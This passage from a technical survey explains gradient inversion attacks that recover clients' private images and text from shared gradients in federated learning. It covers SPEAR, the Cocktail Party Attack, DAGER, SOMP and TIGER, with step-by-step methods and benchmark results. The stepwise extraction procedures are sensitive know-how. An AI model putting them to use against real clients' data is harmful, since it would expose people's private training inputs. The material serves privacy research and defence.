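To split G into two factors of the right size, the attacker needs to know n. If the inputs are linearly independent and so are the error signals, n equals the rank of G, and *SPEAR* finds the batch size this way. In the example, G has rank 2, so there were two inputs. If the rank equals m or d, it can't go any higher, so the attacker learns only that n is at least that large.

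In a language model, where n counts tokens, the rank can be too low. If two sentences begin with the same word, the query projection in GPT-2's first block receives the same vector twice, and the two copies together add at most one to the rank. In models that add position information later, inside attention, every repetition of a token produces the same vector in the first block, wherever it occurs.

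The attacker computes the singular values of G, which measure how far the matrix extends in each independent direction, and counts the nonzero ones. In the example they are about 8.22, 1.55 and 0. Rounding turns the zero into a tiny number, so software needs a threshold below which it treats values as zero. Noise can raise the smallest values until no clear gap separates them from the rest.

Underestimating the number of inputs hurts the attack more than overestimating it, because a low estimate produces a span that leaves out directions the true inputs need. Bouros and Liavas tested this on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using the affine penalty. LPIPS worsened from 0.161 to 0.236 when the attack assumed 12 images, and improved to 0.034 when it assumed 32. They attribute the improvement mainly to the extra outputs, which gave the attack more chances to find images it would otherwise have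 missed while returning duplicates. However, the comparison favours high guesses because they scored only the best 16 of the 32 outputs, assuming that an attacker can recognise and discard failed images.

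## Telling the summed inputs apart

An attacker who knows the span and number of the inputs must still choose among infinitely many sets of vectors that fit the gradient. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that an attacker who also knew the mixing coefficients would only have to solve linear equations. Without the coefficients, the attacker has to assume something about the inputs or the error signals, and the attack fails when that assumption is false.

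### Neurons that respond to one input

In the earlier example with two inputs, one neuron's ratio was exactly x₁ because the error signal of x₂ was zero at that neuron. ReLU often produces such zeros. If a neuron is active for only one input in the batch, its row of G is a multiple of that input, and dividing the row by the neuron's bias gradient recovers the input exactly. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, call such a neuron an exclusively activated neuron.

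To find these neurons, the attacker in Pan and colleagues' method first examines the gradient of the final layer, which computes class scores from the activations of the last ReLU layer. Suppose a batch contains two pictures whose error signals at the final layer are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.6, 0.2). If only the first picture activates a hidden neuron, that neuron's column in the final weight gradient is a multiple of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The column's second entry divided by its first is about −0.67, however strongly the neuron responded. For every neuron that only the second picture activates, the ratio is −1.5. A neuron that both pictures activate equally gives −4, and other shared neurons give other values. A repeated ratio therefore points to exclusive neurons, so the attack needs at least two of them per picture in the last ReLU layer. The signs of the ratios also reveal the labels,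 because only the correct class has a negative error.

The attack then works backwards through the layers. An exclusive neuron's row in its layer's weight gradient is a multiple of one picture's activations in the layer below, so the row's non-zero entries show which neurons that picture activated there. If each earlier ReLU layer has an exclusive neuron for each picture, the attacker can repeat this step down to the first layer. Once the attacker knows every activation pattern and error signal, the gradient equations become linear in the inputs, and a standard solver can solve for the inputs.

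Pan and colleagues reached an average PSNR of 48 decibels on CIFAR-10 batches of eight that met these conditions, compared with 12.5 for Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They recovered every label. A set of retinal photographs came out less clearly, at 20 decibels. They also reported 35 decibels for batches of 128 faces, but only after altering the photographs slightly so that each had enough exclusive neurons.

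Ordinary batches meet the conditions only if they are small. If each neuron were active for a random half of the inputs, the chance that a given neuron was exclusive to a given picture would be 1 in 256 for a batch of eight. A layer of 512 neurons would then have about two exclusive neurons per picture, and a layer of 1,000 about four. Pan and colleagues found that wider layers left more batches open to attack. With 1,000 neurons, over 60% of random batches of eight retinal photographs met the conditions. But for a batch of 20, the chance per neuron would be about one in a million. A malicious server can avoid this limit, as Gong and colleagues do, by choosing weights and biases that are likely to give each input its own exclusive neuron.

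Pan and colleagues also prove that unique reconstruction is impossible under certain conditions. The batch must have more inputs than the first layer has neurons, no input may have an exclusive neuron in that layer, and the layer must have fewer neurons than the input has entries. With more inputs than neurons, the error signals are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c₁ to cₙ, not all zero, for which

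c₁δ₁ + … + cₙδₙ = 0

If the first layer's weights map a non-zero vector v to zero, adding c_i v to each input x_i doesn't change the outputs of that layer or any later one. The first layer's weight gradient changes by (c₁δ₁ + … + cₙδₙ)vᵀ, which is zero, so the altered batch has the same gradient as the original. For eight pictures and a first layer of seven neurons, Pan and colleagues constructed a mostly unrecognisable batch whose gradient differed from the original's by only about 10⁻⁸.

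They found that the inputs in a batch rarely all activate the same neurons in the first layer. As a defence, they suggested a narrow first layer with no ReLU, so that every neuron is active for every input. This design lowered the PSNR of gradient matching by about 20% on the retinal photographs. Many batches meet neither set of conditions, and Pan and colleagues left open whether an attacker could reconstruct them.

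### Using the zeros in the error signals

The SPEAR attack of Dimitrov and colleagues recovers many of these batches. It doesn't need exclusive neurons, but a substantial share of the neurons must be inactive for each input. In a newly initialised ReLU network, about half the entries of each error signal are zero.

Suppose that three independent inputs, A, B and C, pass through a layer with six neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 are inactive for A, so their rows of G are mixtures of B and C alone. Apart from its scale, only one linear function on the span of the inputs is zero for both rows. This function is zero for B and C but not for A. Applying it to any row of G therefore gives that row's coefficient for A, and applying it to all six rows gives A's whole error signal. The table compares this function with the one that results from wrongly choosing neurons 1 and 3:

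| Neuron | Row of G | Function that is zero for neurons 1 and 2 | Function that is zero for neurons 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B + C | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B − 2C | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | A + B | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2A − C | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2B + C | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | A − B + C | 1 | 3 |

The attacker doesn't know the mixtures in the second column but can compute the values in the last two. The correct choice gives an extra zero at neuron 5, while the wrong choice gives only the two zeros the attacker imposed. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, a correct choice makes about half the values zero, and a wrong one usually makes far fewer of them zero.

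The full attack has five steps:

1. Split G into a product LR and read the number of inputs n from its rank.
2. Pick n − 1 neurons at random and find the direction q for which their rows of L, multiplied by q, give zero. The vector Lq is then a candidate error signal.
3. Discard duplicates and candidates with too few zeros. For 400 neurons, a threshold of 39.5% zeros rejects a correct candidate less than once in 100,000 times.
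4. Choose the n independent candidates with the most zeros, and scale them so that they add up to the bias gradient.
5. Compute the inputs and pass them through the layer. Each input should leave inactive exactly those neurons where its error signal is zero. If it doesn't, swap candidates to improve the match, or go back to step 2 for more.

A random choice of n − 1 neurons succeeds with probability roughly n/2ⁿ⁻¹, so each additional input about doubles the work. Sixteen inputs take around 180,000 attempts on average.

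With 200 neurons per layer, SPEAR recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 images on each of several datasets, including ImageNet photographs of 720 by 720 pixels. The copies were exact apart from rounding errors, and each batch took less than three minutes. The attack required no labels or assumptions about what images look like. For batches of 24, its success rate fell to 63%, because more batches needed more than the two billion attempts that Dimitrov and colleagues allowed. With 2,000 neurons per layer, they recovered every batch in the same comparison and needed about one twentieth of the attempts.

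SPEAR can also recover the inputs to later layers. In an untrained network with 400 neurons per layer, an attack on the fifth layer took 70 minutes per batch and timed out on 17 of 100 batches. The biases dominated the outputs of this layer, so the inputs had little effect on which neurons were active. After 5,000 training steps, the same attack took less than a minute and succeeded more than 95% of the time.

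The practical limit of about 25 inputs comes from computing time. Dimitrov and colleagues show that, for batches much smaller than the layer, an exhaustive search would succeed with high probability, so the gradient still determines the inputs when the search is too slow to finish. To speed up the search, they first ran gradient matching and used the blurry images it produced to guess which neurons each input left inactive. With 2,000 neurons, this recovered six of ten batches of 100 images exactly. In the other four, the attack found more than 97 of the 100 directions.

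*SPEAR++* replaces the random choices with an optimisation method from dictionary learning, a field that studies how to write data as combinations of a few unknown building blocks. The attack looks for a direction q of length one that minimises the sum of the absolute values in Lq. This sum stands in for the number of non-zero entries, which changes in jumps and is therefore hard to minimise directly. The attack starts from up to a million random directions, then filters the results as SPEAR does. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that it recovered almost perfectly, with an average PSNR above 90:

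| Neurons per layer | Smallest batch shown | Middle batch | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 images: 95% | 25 images: 77% | 30 images: 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 images: 100% | 100 images: 41% | 150 images: 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 images: 100% | 150 images: 100% | 210 images: 7% |

A different optimiser raised the success rate for 210 images from 7% to 77%, but did no better in any other test. The researchers describe the largest recoverable batch as growing slightly more slowly than the width, but the difference seems larger in their results. With 20 times as many neurons, the largest tested batch with a success rate of at least 95% was only 7.5 times as large.

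### Why smooth activations are harder

SPEAR and *SPEAR++* depend on the exact zeros that ReLU produces, but many transformers use activation functions that don't produce them. The slope of GELU is about −0.08 at an input of −1 and −0.01 at −3, so an error signal that passes back through GELU at such neurons is small but not zero. SwiGLU, another common choice, passes one of two parallel up-projections through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other. The error signals of both projections contain factors that are almost never exactly zero.

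An attacker could treat small values as zeros, as Dimitrov and colleagues do when the gradient is noisy. But a wrong candidate can also have small entries, and there would no longer be a clear pattern of active and inactive neurons to match in the final check. The experiments with both attacks used ReLU networks, and Bouros and Liavas note that the exact recovery guarantees do not directly extend to activations without zeros.

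Even in a transformer with ReLU, these zeros would appear only in the MLP, in the error signals of the up-projection and the inputs to the down-projection. No activation function directly follows the query, key and value projections. The number of inputs is also a problem, because each token is a separate input. The batch of 32 sentences in the *DAGER* experiment had 391 tokens, almost twice as many inputs as the largest batch in the *SPEAR++* tests.

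### Treating the inputs as independent signals

The Cocktail Party Attack of Kariyappa and colleagues works even without zeros in the error signals. It uses blind source separation, which recovers several signals from mixtures with unknown coefficients. The usual method, independent component analysis, assumes that the signals are statistically independent and that their values don't follow a normal distribution. Adding independent signals tends to bring the distribution of values closer to normal. A mixture of photographs should therefore have more normally distributed pixel values than a single photograph, so the attacker can look for combinations of the mixtures that are as far from normal as possible.

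The attack first centres and rescales the gradient rows so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. It then starts with a random n by n unmixing matrix, whose rows each combine the gradient rows into a candidate picture. An optimiser adjusts the matrix to make the pixel values less normally distributed, keep the matrix rows from pointing in similar directions, and reduce differences between neighbouring pixels. The method can't determine a picture's scale or sign, so the attacker rescales the result and chooses between the picture and its negative by eye.

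Kariyappa and colleagues removed each goal separately and tested the attack on batches of 32 Tiny-ImageNet pictures. Removing the goal of non-normal values worsened LPIPS only from 0.081 to 0.092. Removing smoothness worsened it to 0.368, and removing the penalty on similar rows worsened it to 0.546, because the attack returned the same picture several times. Their main results give 0.164 for batches of this size, so the differences are more informative than the values. The attack therefore relied heavily on the smoothness of natural images. Token vectors have no neighbouring pixels, so this part of the method has no direct equivalent for text.

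The main tests used a trained network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an LPIPS of 0.101 for batches of eight, against 0.283 for gradient matching. For batches of 256, the two were almost equal, at 0.610 and 0.614. The attack did better on the larger Tiny-ImageNet pictures, scoring 0.388 against 0.720 for batches of 256. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search, which doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

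They also attacked VGG-16, a convolutional classifier whose first linear layer has 4,096 neurons. They recovered the features that enter this layer, then searched for images that would produce them. Instead of smoothness, they used the fact that features after a ReLU are never negative and often zero. Their attack had an LPIPS of 0.483 for batches of 32 and 0.509 for batches of 1,024. Gradient matching had 0.536 for batches of 32 and 0.652 for batches of 256, and ran out of memory on larger batches.

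The attack needs at least as many neurons as inputs, so a client can prevent it by using a batch with more inputs than the layer has neurons. Related inputs, such as several photographs of the same scene, would weaken the assumption that the inputs are independent.

### Adding the span to gradient matching

Bouros and Liavas use the rest of the network to separate the inputs. A mixture of images can lie in the span, but it will usually produce the wrong error signals, so its gradient won't match the client's. They therefore keep gradient matching and restrict its search, using either the span of each linear layer's inputs (the linear version) or the smaller set of weighted averages that the bias gradient provides (the affine version).

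In the soft variants, the optimiser adjusts the pixels freely, and a penalty grows with the distance between each layer's candidate inputs and the estimated set. The hard variants build every picture from vectors that describe the first layer's set, so the optimiser adjusts only the vectors' coefficients. They keep the penalties for later layers.

The test networks had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, followed by an output layer. Each attack ran for 25,000 steps, and the scores are averages over five batches. The tables give LPIPS with ReLU before the slash and with leaky ReLU after it. "Gradient matching" is the method of Geiping and colleagues. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

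| Attack | 16 images | 32 images | 64 images | 128 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 0.206 / 0.153 | 0.350 / 0.252 | 0.482 / 0.481 | 0.565 / 0.574 | 0.597 / 0.599 |
| Cocktail Party | 0.162 / 0.163 | 0.205 / 0.210 | 0.286 / 0.305 | 0.517 / 0.523 | 0.577 / 0.580 |
| Soft linear | 0.077 / 0.107 | 0.135 / 0.115 | 0.358 / 0.263 | 0.504 / 0.516 | 0.580 / 0.585 |
| Hard linear | 0.135 / 0.057 | 0.277 / 0.216 | 0.450 / 0.448 | 0.544 / 0.577 | 0.587 / 0.597 |
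| Soft affine | 0.161 / 0.087 | 0.137 / 0.087 | 0.206 / 0.139 | 0.474 / 0.481 | 0.587 / 0.581 |
| Hard affine | 0.119 / 0.089 | 0.118 / 0.088 | 0.307 / 0.216 | 0.484 / 0.520 | 0.587 / 0.595 |

No single variant of the restricted attack was best at every batch size. The best one at each size clearly beat the Cocktail Party Attack for batches of up to 64, but its lead was small at 128 and gone at 256. At 256, every attack scored close to 0.6, although the first layer still had twice as many neurons as the batch had images.

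The choice of activation function mattered much more on Tiny-ImageNet:

| Attack | 16 images | 32 images | 64 images | 128 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 0.469 / 0.115 | 0.634 / 0.192 | 0.703 / 0.329 | 0.726 / 0.406 | 0.739 / 0.556 |
| Cocktail Party | 0.156 / 0.156 | 0.182 / 0.182 | 0.230 / 0.229 | 0.275 / 0.274 | 0.387 / 0.394 |
| Soft linear | 0.083 / 0.030 | 0.616 / 0.037 | 0.682 / 0.068 | 0.701 / 0.127 | 0.704 / 0.355 |
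| Hard linear | 0.116 / 0.037 | 0.688 / 0.053 | 0.768 / 0.135 | 0.770 / 0.263 | 0.728 / 0.537 |
| Soft affine | 0.186 / 0.054 | 0.366 / 0.062 | 0.563 / 0.067 | 0.664 / 0.092 | 0.685 / 0.331 |
| Hard affine | 0.149 / 0.067 | 0.474 / 0.102 | 0.597 / 0.087 | 0.681 / 0.174 | 0.690 / 0.599 |

With ReLU, all four variants did much worse than the Cocktail Party Attack for batches of 32 or more. Bouros and Liavas attribute this to a poor estimate of the span for the second hidden layer, which had at most ten active neurons. With leaky ReLU, both soft variants beat the two older attacks at every batch size.

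That explanation is incomplete, because plain gradient matching doesn't use the span, yet its LPIPS for 32 images also improved from 0.634 to 0.192 with leaky ReLU. The inactive neurons probably left the optimiser with too little information from the later layers. The Cocktail Party Attack uses only the first layer's gradient, and its scores hardly changed. That gradient therefore still contained enough information to separate the pictures, even where the restricted attacks failed.

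Overestimating the batch size, which helped with 16 CIFAR-10 images, also helped with 32. Assuming 64 improved the soft affine score from 0.137 to 0.043, while assuming only 26 worsened it to 0.221. Overestimating helped little or not at all with larger batches. For 64 images, assuming 96 improved the score from 0.206 to 0.200, and for 128 images, assuming 160 worsened it slightly, from 0.474 to 0.483. The overestimates were proportionally smaller for these batches, which may explain part of the difference.

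On VGG-16, Bouros and Liavas compared the recovered features with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Without the labels, the Cocktail Party Attack was best for every batch size except 16. For 256 images, it reached 0.919 and the best restricted attack reached 0.658. When the attacker knew the labels, the hard linear variant improved from 0.614 to 0.957 at the same batch size. The Cocktail Party Attack doesn't use labels, so it stayed at 0.919.

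## Attention projections: testing tokens against the gradient

Text inputs come from a finite list, which makes them easier to separate than images in one respect. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so an attacker who knows the span of a layer's inputs can test each token in turn instead of searching all possible vectors.

### Why attention does not hide the tokens

Attention combines information from different tokens, which might seem to protect them. But the mixing happens after the query, key and value projections. Each projection still receives one vector per token. If X has one row per token, the gradient of the query projection is

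G_Q = Δ_Q X

The key and value gradients have the same form, with their own error signals. The mixing changes those error signals, and therefore the proportions in which each row of the gradient combines the token vectors, but it doesn't change the vectors themselves.

*DAGER* describes its attack for the query gradient and treats the key and value gradients as interchangeable with it, but the three differ slightly. In a causal model such as GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query is. Its query error signal is therefore zero, and that block's query gradient contains nothing about the token. Adding the same vector to every key in a GPT-2 sequence leaves all attention weights unchanged, so the sequence's key error signals add up to zero and are therefore linearly dependent.

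The value gradient has neither gap. Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 keeps the three projections in a single matrix, so an attacker gets all three gradients together. Some other models, including Gemma, put a fixed start token first, which the attacker already knows.

### The attack step by step

There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts in GPT-2's vocabulary, far too many to try. Testing every token separately at each of the ten positions takes only about 500,000 tests. *DAGER* does this in the first block and then uses the second block to join the tokens into sentences:

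1. Compute a set of perpendicular directions that span the first block's query gradient.
2. For every vocabulary token at every position, compute the vector that would enter the first block. In GPT-2, this is the token's vector plus the position's vector, normalised.
3. Measure the distance from this vector to the span, and keep the token if the distance is below 10⁻⁵. This gives a pool of candidates for each position, covering all sentences in the batch. The last position with a candidate gives the length of the longest sentence.
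4. Run each candidate for the first position through the first block. Compare the result with the span of the second block's query gradient, and keep the candidate if the distance is below 10⁻³.
5. Extend each surviving beginning with every candidate for the next position, and test the new token's vector in the second block in the same way. Continue until no extension passes.

Suppose a batch contains "The film drags" and "A plot works". The first block gives the pools {The, A}, {film, plot} and {drags, works}, but not which words belong together. In the second block, the vector for a word in second place also contains information about the first word, so the vector for "film" lies in the span when it follows "The" but almost certainly doesn't when it follows "A". The attack keeps "The film" and "A plot", then tests both words from the third pool after each.

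The attack needs neither labels nor a language model to favour fluent text. It runs candidates through only one block, so it never computes a full gradient for a candidate.

### Why wrong tokens fail

For the batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens mentioned earlier, the span leaves out at least 377 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A wrong vector passes the test only if its components in all of those dimensions are almost zero. A random vector would have about 70% of its length outside the span, far above a threshold of 10⁻⁵.

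The first-block test reduced the 50,257 possible first tokens to fewer than 300 over a wide range of thresholds. Some wrong tokens probably survived because vocabulary vectors resemble one another more than randomly spread vectors would. The second-block test then left exactly the 32 true first tokens. Checking a first token this way doesn't require the rest of the sentence, because in a causal model the first token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens.

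The attack rejects true tokens if the thresholds are too strict and accepts wrong ones if they are too loose. The second threshold is looser, presumably because rounding errors accumulate in the first block. The right value depends on the model. When Kalikman and colleagues ran the attack on Gemma-3-4B, they had to relax the second threshold to 10⁻¹ because stricter values removed true tokens.

Another threshold determines which singular values of the gradient count as zero. *DAGER* sets it between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, with lower values for larger batches. When the number of tokens approaches d, this threshold is not enough to exclude wrong tokens. The attack therefore keeps at most d − 20 directions (748 for GPT-2) and drops the weakest. True vectors then no longer lie exactly in the span, but they may still be closer to it than wrong ones.

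This cutoff raised the average ROUGE-1 from 75.0 to 92.9 for batches of 64 short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and from 0 to 30.3 for batches of 128 sentences from CoLA, a collection of short example sentences from linguistics. The score stayed at 0 for batches of 128 longer film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes.

### Greedy search and exhaustive search

With causal attention, the attack can check a sentence from left to right. Suppose a batch has 32 sentences of 12 tokens and each pool contains 32 candidates. At each position, the attack extends 32 beginnings with 32 candidates, so it needs about 11,000 tests in total. Trying every combination of candidates from the 12 pools would take about 10¹⁸ tests. According to the analysis in *DAGER*, the time to assemble sentences in GPT-2 grows with the cube of both the batch size and the sentence length.

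Many newer decoders, including the LLaMA models, use rotary position embeddings, which add position information inside attention, after the query and key projections. The first-block test then gives only one pool of tokens for the whole batch, without their positions. The second-block test can still recover the order, but it has to check every token in the pool at each position. The assembly time grows with the fourth power of the sentence length.

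In an encoder such as BERT, each token's vector in the second block depends on the whole sentence, including the words that come later, so the attacker can't test the beginning of a sentence separately and has to guess the whole sentence at once. With B candidates at each of P positions, there are Bᴾ possible sentences.

*DAGER* reduces this number with several shortcuts. The positions of end-of-sentence tokens reveal the sentence lengths, so the attack recovers the shortest sentence first and then removes its words from the pools. At each position, it keeps only the B candidates closest to the span. If more than 10 million combinations remain, it tests a random sample of 10 million.

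For a sentence of 20 tokens, two candidates per position give about a million combinations, which is below the limit. Four candidates give about a trillion, so the sample covers only one combination in 100,000. The results on BERT follow this pattern. For Rotten Tomatoes sentences, which typically have 10 to 27 words, recovery was almost perfect for batches of two but much worse for batches of four. For CoLA sentences, typically four to nine words long, recovery was still good for batches of four.

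### Comparison with TAG and LAMP

The comparison in *DAGER* includes two older attacks. TAG, from 2021, adapts gradient matching to text. LAMP, from 2022, alternates between adjusting token vectors and rearranging words, and uses a language model to favour fluent sentences. The table gives ROUGE-1 before the slash and ROUGE-2 after it, averaged over 100 batches:

| Model and dataset | Attack | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences |
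|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | TAG | 7.0 / 0.5 | 8.0 / 1.4 | 7.8 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 0.4 |
| | LAMP | 73.3 / 43.3 | 26.8 / 11.0 | 13.4 / 3.9 | 8.9 / 1.9 |
| | *DAGER* | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | 7.1 / 0.1 | 7.0 / 0.1 | 6.2 / 0.1 | 6.1 / 0.1 |
| | LAMP | 31.4 / 9.3 | 11.2 / 0.9 | 6.3 / 0.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| | *DAGER* | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.3 | 100 / 99.9 |
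| BERT, CoLA | TAG | 78.9 / 10.3 | 68.9 / 7.7 | 56.3 / 6.8 | 45.9 / 3.9 |
| | LAMP | 89.6 / 51.9 | 77.8 / 31.5 | 66.2 / 21.8 | 52.9 / 13.1 |
| | *DAGER* | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | 60.1 / 3.3 | 49.2 / 3.0 | 33.7 / 1.6 | 25.4 / 0.9 |
| | LAMP | 64.7 / 16.5 | 46.4 / 7.6 | 35.1 / 4.2 | 27.3 / 2.0 |
| | *DAGER* | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 96.5 | 66.8 / 50.1 | 37.1 / 11.4 |

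The older attacks, TAG and LAMP, did better on BERT than on GPT-2, so their results alone would have suggested that GPT-2 was the safer model. The span test did better on GPT-2, where it can work from left to right.

The span test was also faster on GPT-2. For 100 batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences, it took 3.5 hours, compared with about 10 hours for TAG and 67 for LAMP. On BERT, the same number of batches took 195 hours, more than twice as long as LAMP.

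The attack on GPT-2 works on long texts if the total number of tokens stays below d, which is larger in wider models. In a single experiment on text from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to 512 tokens, the attack recovered everything, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1.

When the model is trained to predict the next token, the last token of each sequence is only a target. It never enters the model as an input, so the span test can't find it. Scores for this task were still above 99 for batches of 16.

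### SOMP: choosing sentences by their gradients

When the number of tokens approaches d, the span test accepts too many candidates. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attack uses spans to rank candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, then makes the final choice by comparing whole gradients.

The attack first divides the query gradient into one slice per attention head. It ranks tokens by how well they fit the heads' spans, how consistent that fit is across heads, and how many near-zero values they produce when multiplied by the MLP gradient. It keeps 960 to 3,200 tokens, depending on the batch size. A head in GPT-2 has only 64 dimensions, so a few dozen tokens can fill its span. Fit within a head is therefore weaker evidence than a test in all 768 dimensions, so it makes sense to combine it with other evidence.

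Next, the attack builds sentences with a beam search, which extends several beginnings in parallel and drops the worst at each step. It scores each candidate by how well it fits the second block's spans, with a preference for fluent text and a penalty for repetition.

The last stage treats the client's gradient g as a weighted sum of the gradients of a few candidate sentences:

g ≈ α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

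The attack uses orthogonal matching pursuit. It computes a gradient for each candidate sentence and picks the sentence whose gradient best matches the direction of g. It then fits a weight for that gradient, subtracts the weighted gradient from g, and looks for the candidate that best matches the remainder. After each choice, it refits all the weights together. It stops when it has chosen as many sentences as the batch contains, or when almost nothing of g remains.

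A candidate's gradient also depends on its label, which the attacker doesn't know, so Li and Li use the same made-up label for every candidate. This is harmless for a two-class task with cross-entropy loss, because changing the label only rescales the gradient and reverses its sign, and the fitted weight compensates for both.

They tested the attack on film reviews from the IMDB dataset, cut to at most 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GRAB, from 2024, combines continuous optimisation with a discrete search. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2:

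| Attack | 1 review | 2 reviews | 4 reviews | 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 31.9 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 7.6 | 5.1 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 0.3 |
| GRAB | 46.1 / 33.4 | 38.1 / 21.7 | 33.1 / 9.2 | 19.7 / 2.0 |
| *DAGER* | 99.2 / 94.3 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 69.3 / 39.2 |
| SOMP | 99.5 / 96.5 | 98.3 / 93.6 | 94.4 / 89.3 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

For batches of 16 reviews, Li and Li report scores of 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for *DAGER*. They label these scores ROUGE-L, but the label may be wrong, because their "ROUGE-L" scores for both attacks on four and eight IMDB reviews are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores above. SOMP's score is slightly higher for 16 reviews than for eight. One likely reason is that it used a beam twice as wide for the larger batch. In a separate test with eight reviews, widening the beam from 6 to 12 raised the score from 66.4 to 79.3.

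Li and Li's results on GPT-2 are harder to interpret. For eight IMDB reviews, they report a ROUGE-1 of 68.2 for *DAGER*. Full reviews often have more than 200 words, so eight of them would contain far more tokens than GPT-2 has dimensions (768), and the span test should then fail almost completely. The examples they print are only a sentence or two long, so the texts may have been much shorter than the 512-token limit. If so, this experiment is less informative about the situation they designed their attack for.

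The two attacks scored similarly on short sentences. For batches of eight CoLA sentences on GPT-J, SOMP had a ROUGE-1 of 98.7 and *DAGER* had 94.8. On a single short sentence with GPT-2, SOMP took 7 seconds and *DAGER* took 3. With 16 IMDB reviews, SOMP took between 672 and 1,308 seconds, depending on the beam width, and *DAGER* took 1,127.

Removing the matching stage reduced quality more than any other change Li and Li tried, especially for large batches and long texts. The attack does not guarantee recovery, and it cannot recover a true token once the first stage drops it. Li and Li also report recovering meaningful text from batches as large as 128, and the attack worked in all five languages they tested. For batches of 16 on Qwen3-8B, scores ranged from 72.8 for French to 84.4 for Chinese.

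### TIGER: combining spans from several layers

Another weakness is that a fixed threshold for accepting tokens turns a small numerical error into a wrong decision, and one wrong decision can end the search. TIGER, the attack of Kalikman and colleagues, has no such thresholds. It starts with a random vector in place of a token and gradually adjusts it to fit the spans of up to 15 blocks at once.

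Let z_l be the vector that enters block l when the attacker runs the guess through the model, scaled to length one, and let P_l z_l be the nearest point in that block's span. The attack minimises

‖z₁ − P₁z₁‖² + ‖z₂ − P₂z₂‖² + … + ‖z₁₅ − P₁₅z₁₅‖²

Without the scaling, the optimiser could reduce the distances by shrinking the vectors towards zero. The attack runs 3,000 steps from each of 500 starting points, keeps the best result and replaces it with the vocabulary token that points in the most similar direction. It draws the starting points from a distribution that resembles real token vectors at the same position in public text. Using IMDB reviews instead of Wikipedia articles as the public text made almost no difference, but choosing each number in a starting vector independently reduced ROUGE-1 on Gemma from 54.9 to 24.3.

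Kalikman and colleagues found that reconstructions improved quickly over the first few blocks and levelled off at 10 to 15, while the running time kept growing. Unlike the image attack of Bouros and Liavas, TIGER doesn't match gradients, so it doesn't need to know or guess the labels.

For causal models, the attack recovers one token at a time, keeping the earlier tokens fixed. Every true first token in the batch fits the spans equally well, so the attack could find the same one for each sequence. A penalty therefore steers it away from directions that previously recovered first tokens explain. Without this penalty, ROUGE-1 fell from 54.9 to 32.0 in a test with slightly noisy gradients.

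The main tests on Gemma-3-4B used sequences of 16 tokens from Wikipedia. The noise consisted of random numbers with standard deviation σ, added to every entry of the gradient. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Attack and noise | 1 sequence | 2 sequences | 4 sequences | 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER*, no noise | 93.7 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 85.8 |
| TIGER, no noise | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
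| TIGER, σ = 10⁻⁵ | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| TIGER, σ = 10⁻⁴ | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| TIGER, σ = 10⁻³ | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

*DAGER* scored zero at all of these noise levels, but this comparison probably understates what it can do. The original paper includes a version for noisy gradients that averages distances over several layers, which scored a ROUGE-1 of 74.0 on single sentences with GPT-2 at σ = 10⁻⁵.

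The two papers also report different results for rounded gradients. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while *DAGER* again scored zero. But the original *DAGER* paper reports scores above 99 with 16-bit versions of two LLaMA models. The gap could come from the papers' different models and thresholds, or from differences in how many digits 16-bit formats keep. Either way, a client can't rely on 16-bit gradients for protection.

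The largest advance is on encoders. EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million parameters, uses rotary position embeddings, so the first-block test gives a single unordered pool of tokens, and the attacker can't restore the order from left to right. Kalikman and colleagues estimate that two sequences of 16 tokens would leave about 1.3 × 10³⁵ arrangements to check.

TIGER avoids this search by adjusting all the vectors in the batch together. Each vector has a fixed position in its sequence, and attention makes the vectors in later blocks depend on that position. The attack also requires the recovered vectors together to cover the whole span of each block. Without this requirement, several sequences can end up with the same text. In ten test batches of four sequences, the attack without it never found four different sequences, and ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4.

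With 16-token sequences and no noise, TIGER had a ROUGE-1 of 90.8 for one sequence and 60.3 for 16 sequences, compared with 9.8 and 23.3 for LAMP. Word order was harder to recover than the words themselves. For a single sequence of 256 tokens, TIGER scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but 26.5 on ROUGE-L. Its encoder results were much more sensitive to noise. At σ = 10⁻⁵, the score for one 16-token sequence fell to 48.1, and for 16 sequences TIGER was no better than LAMP.

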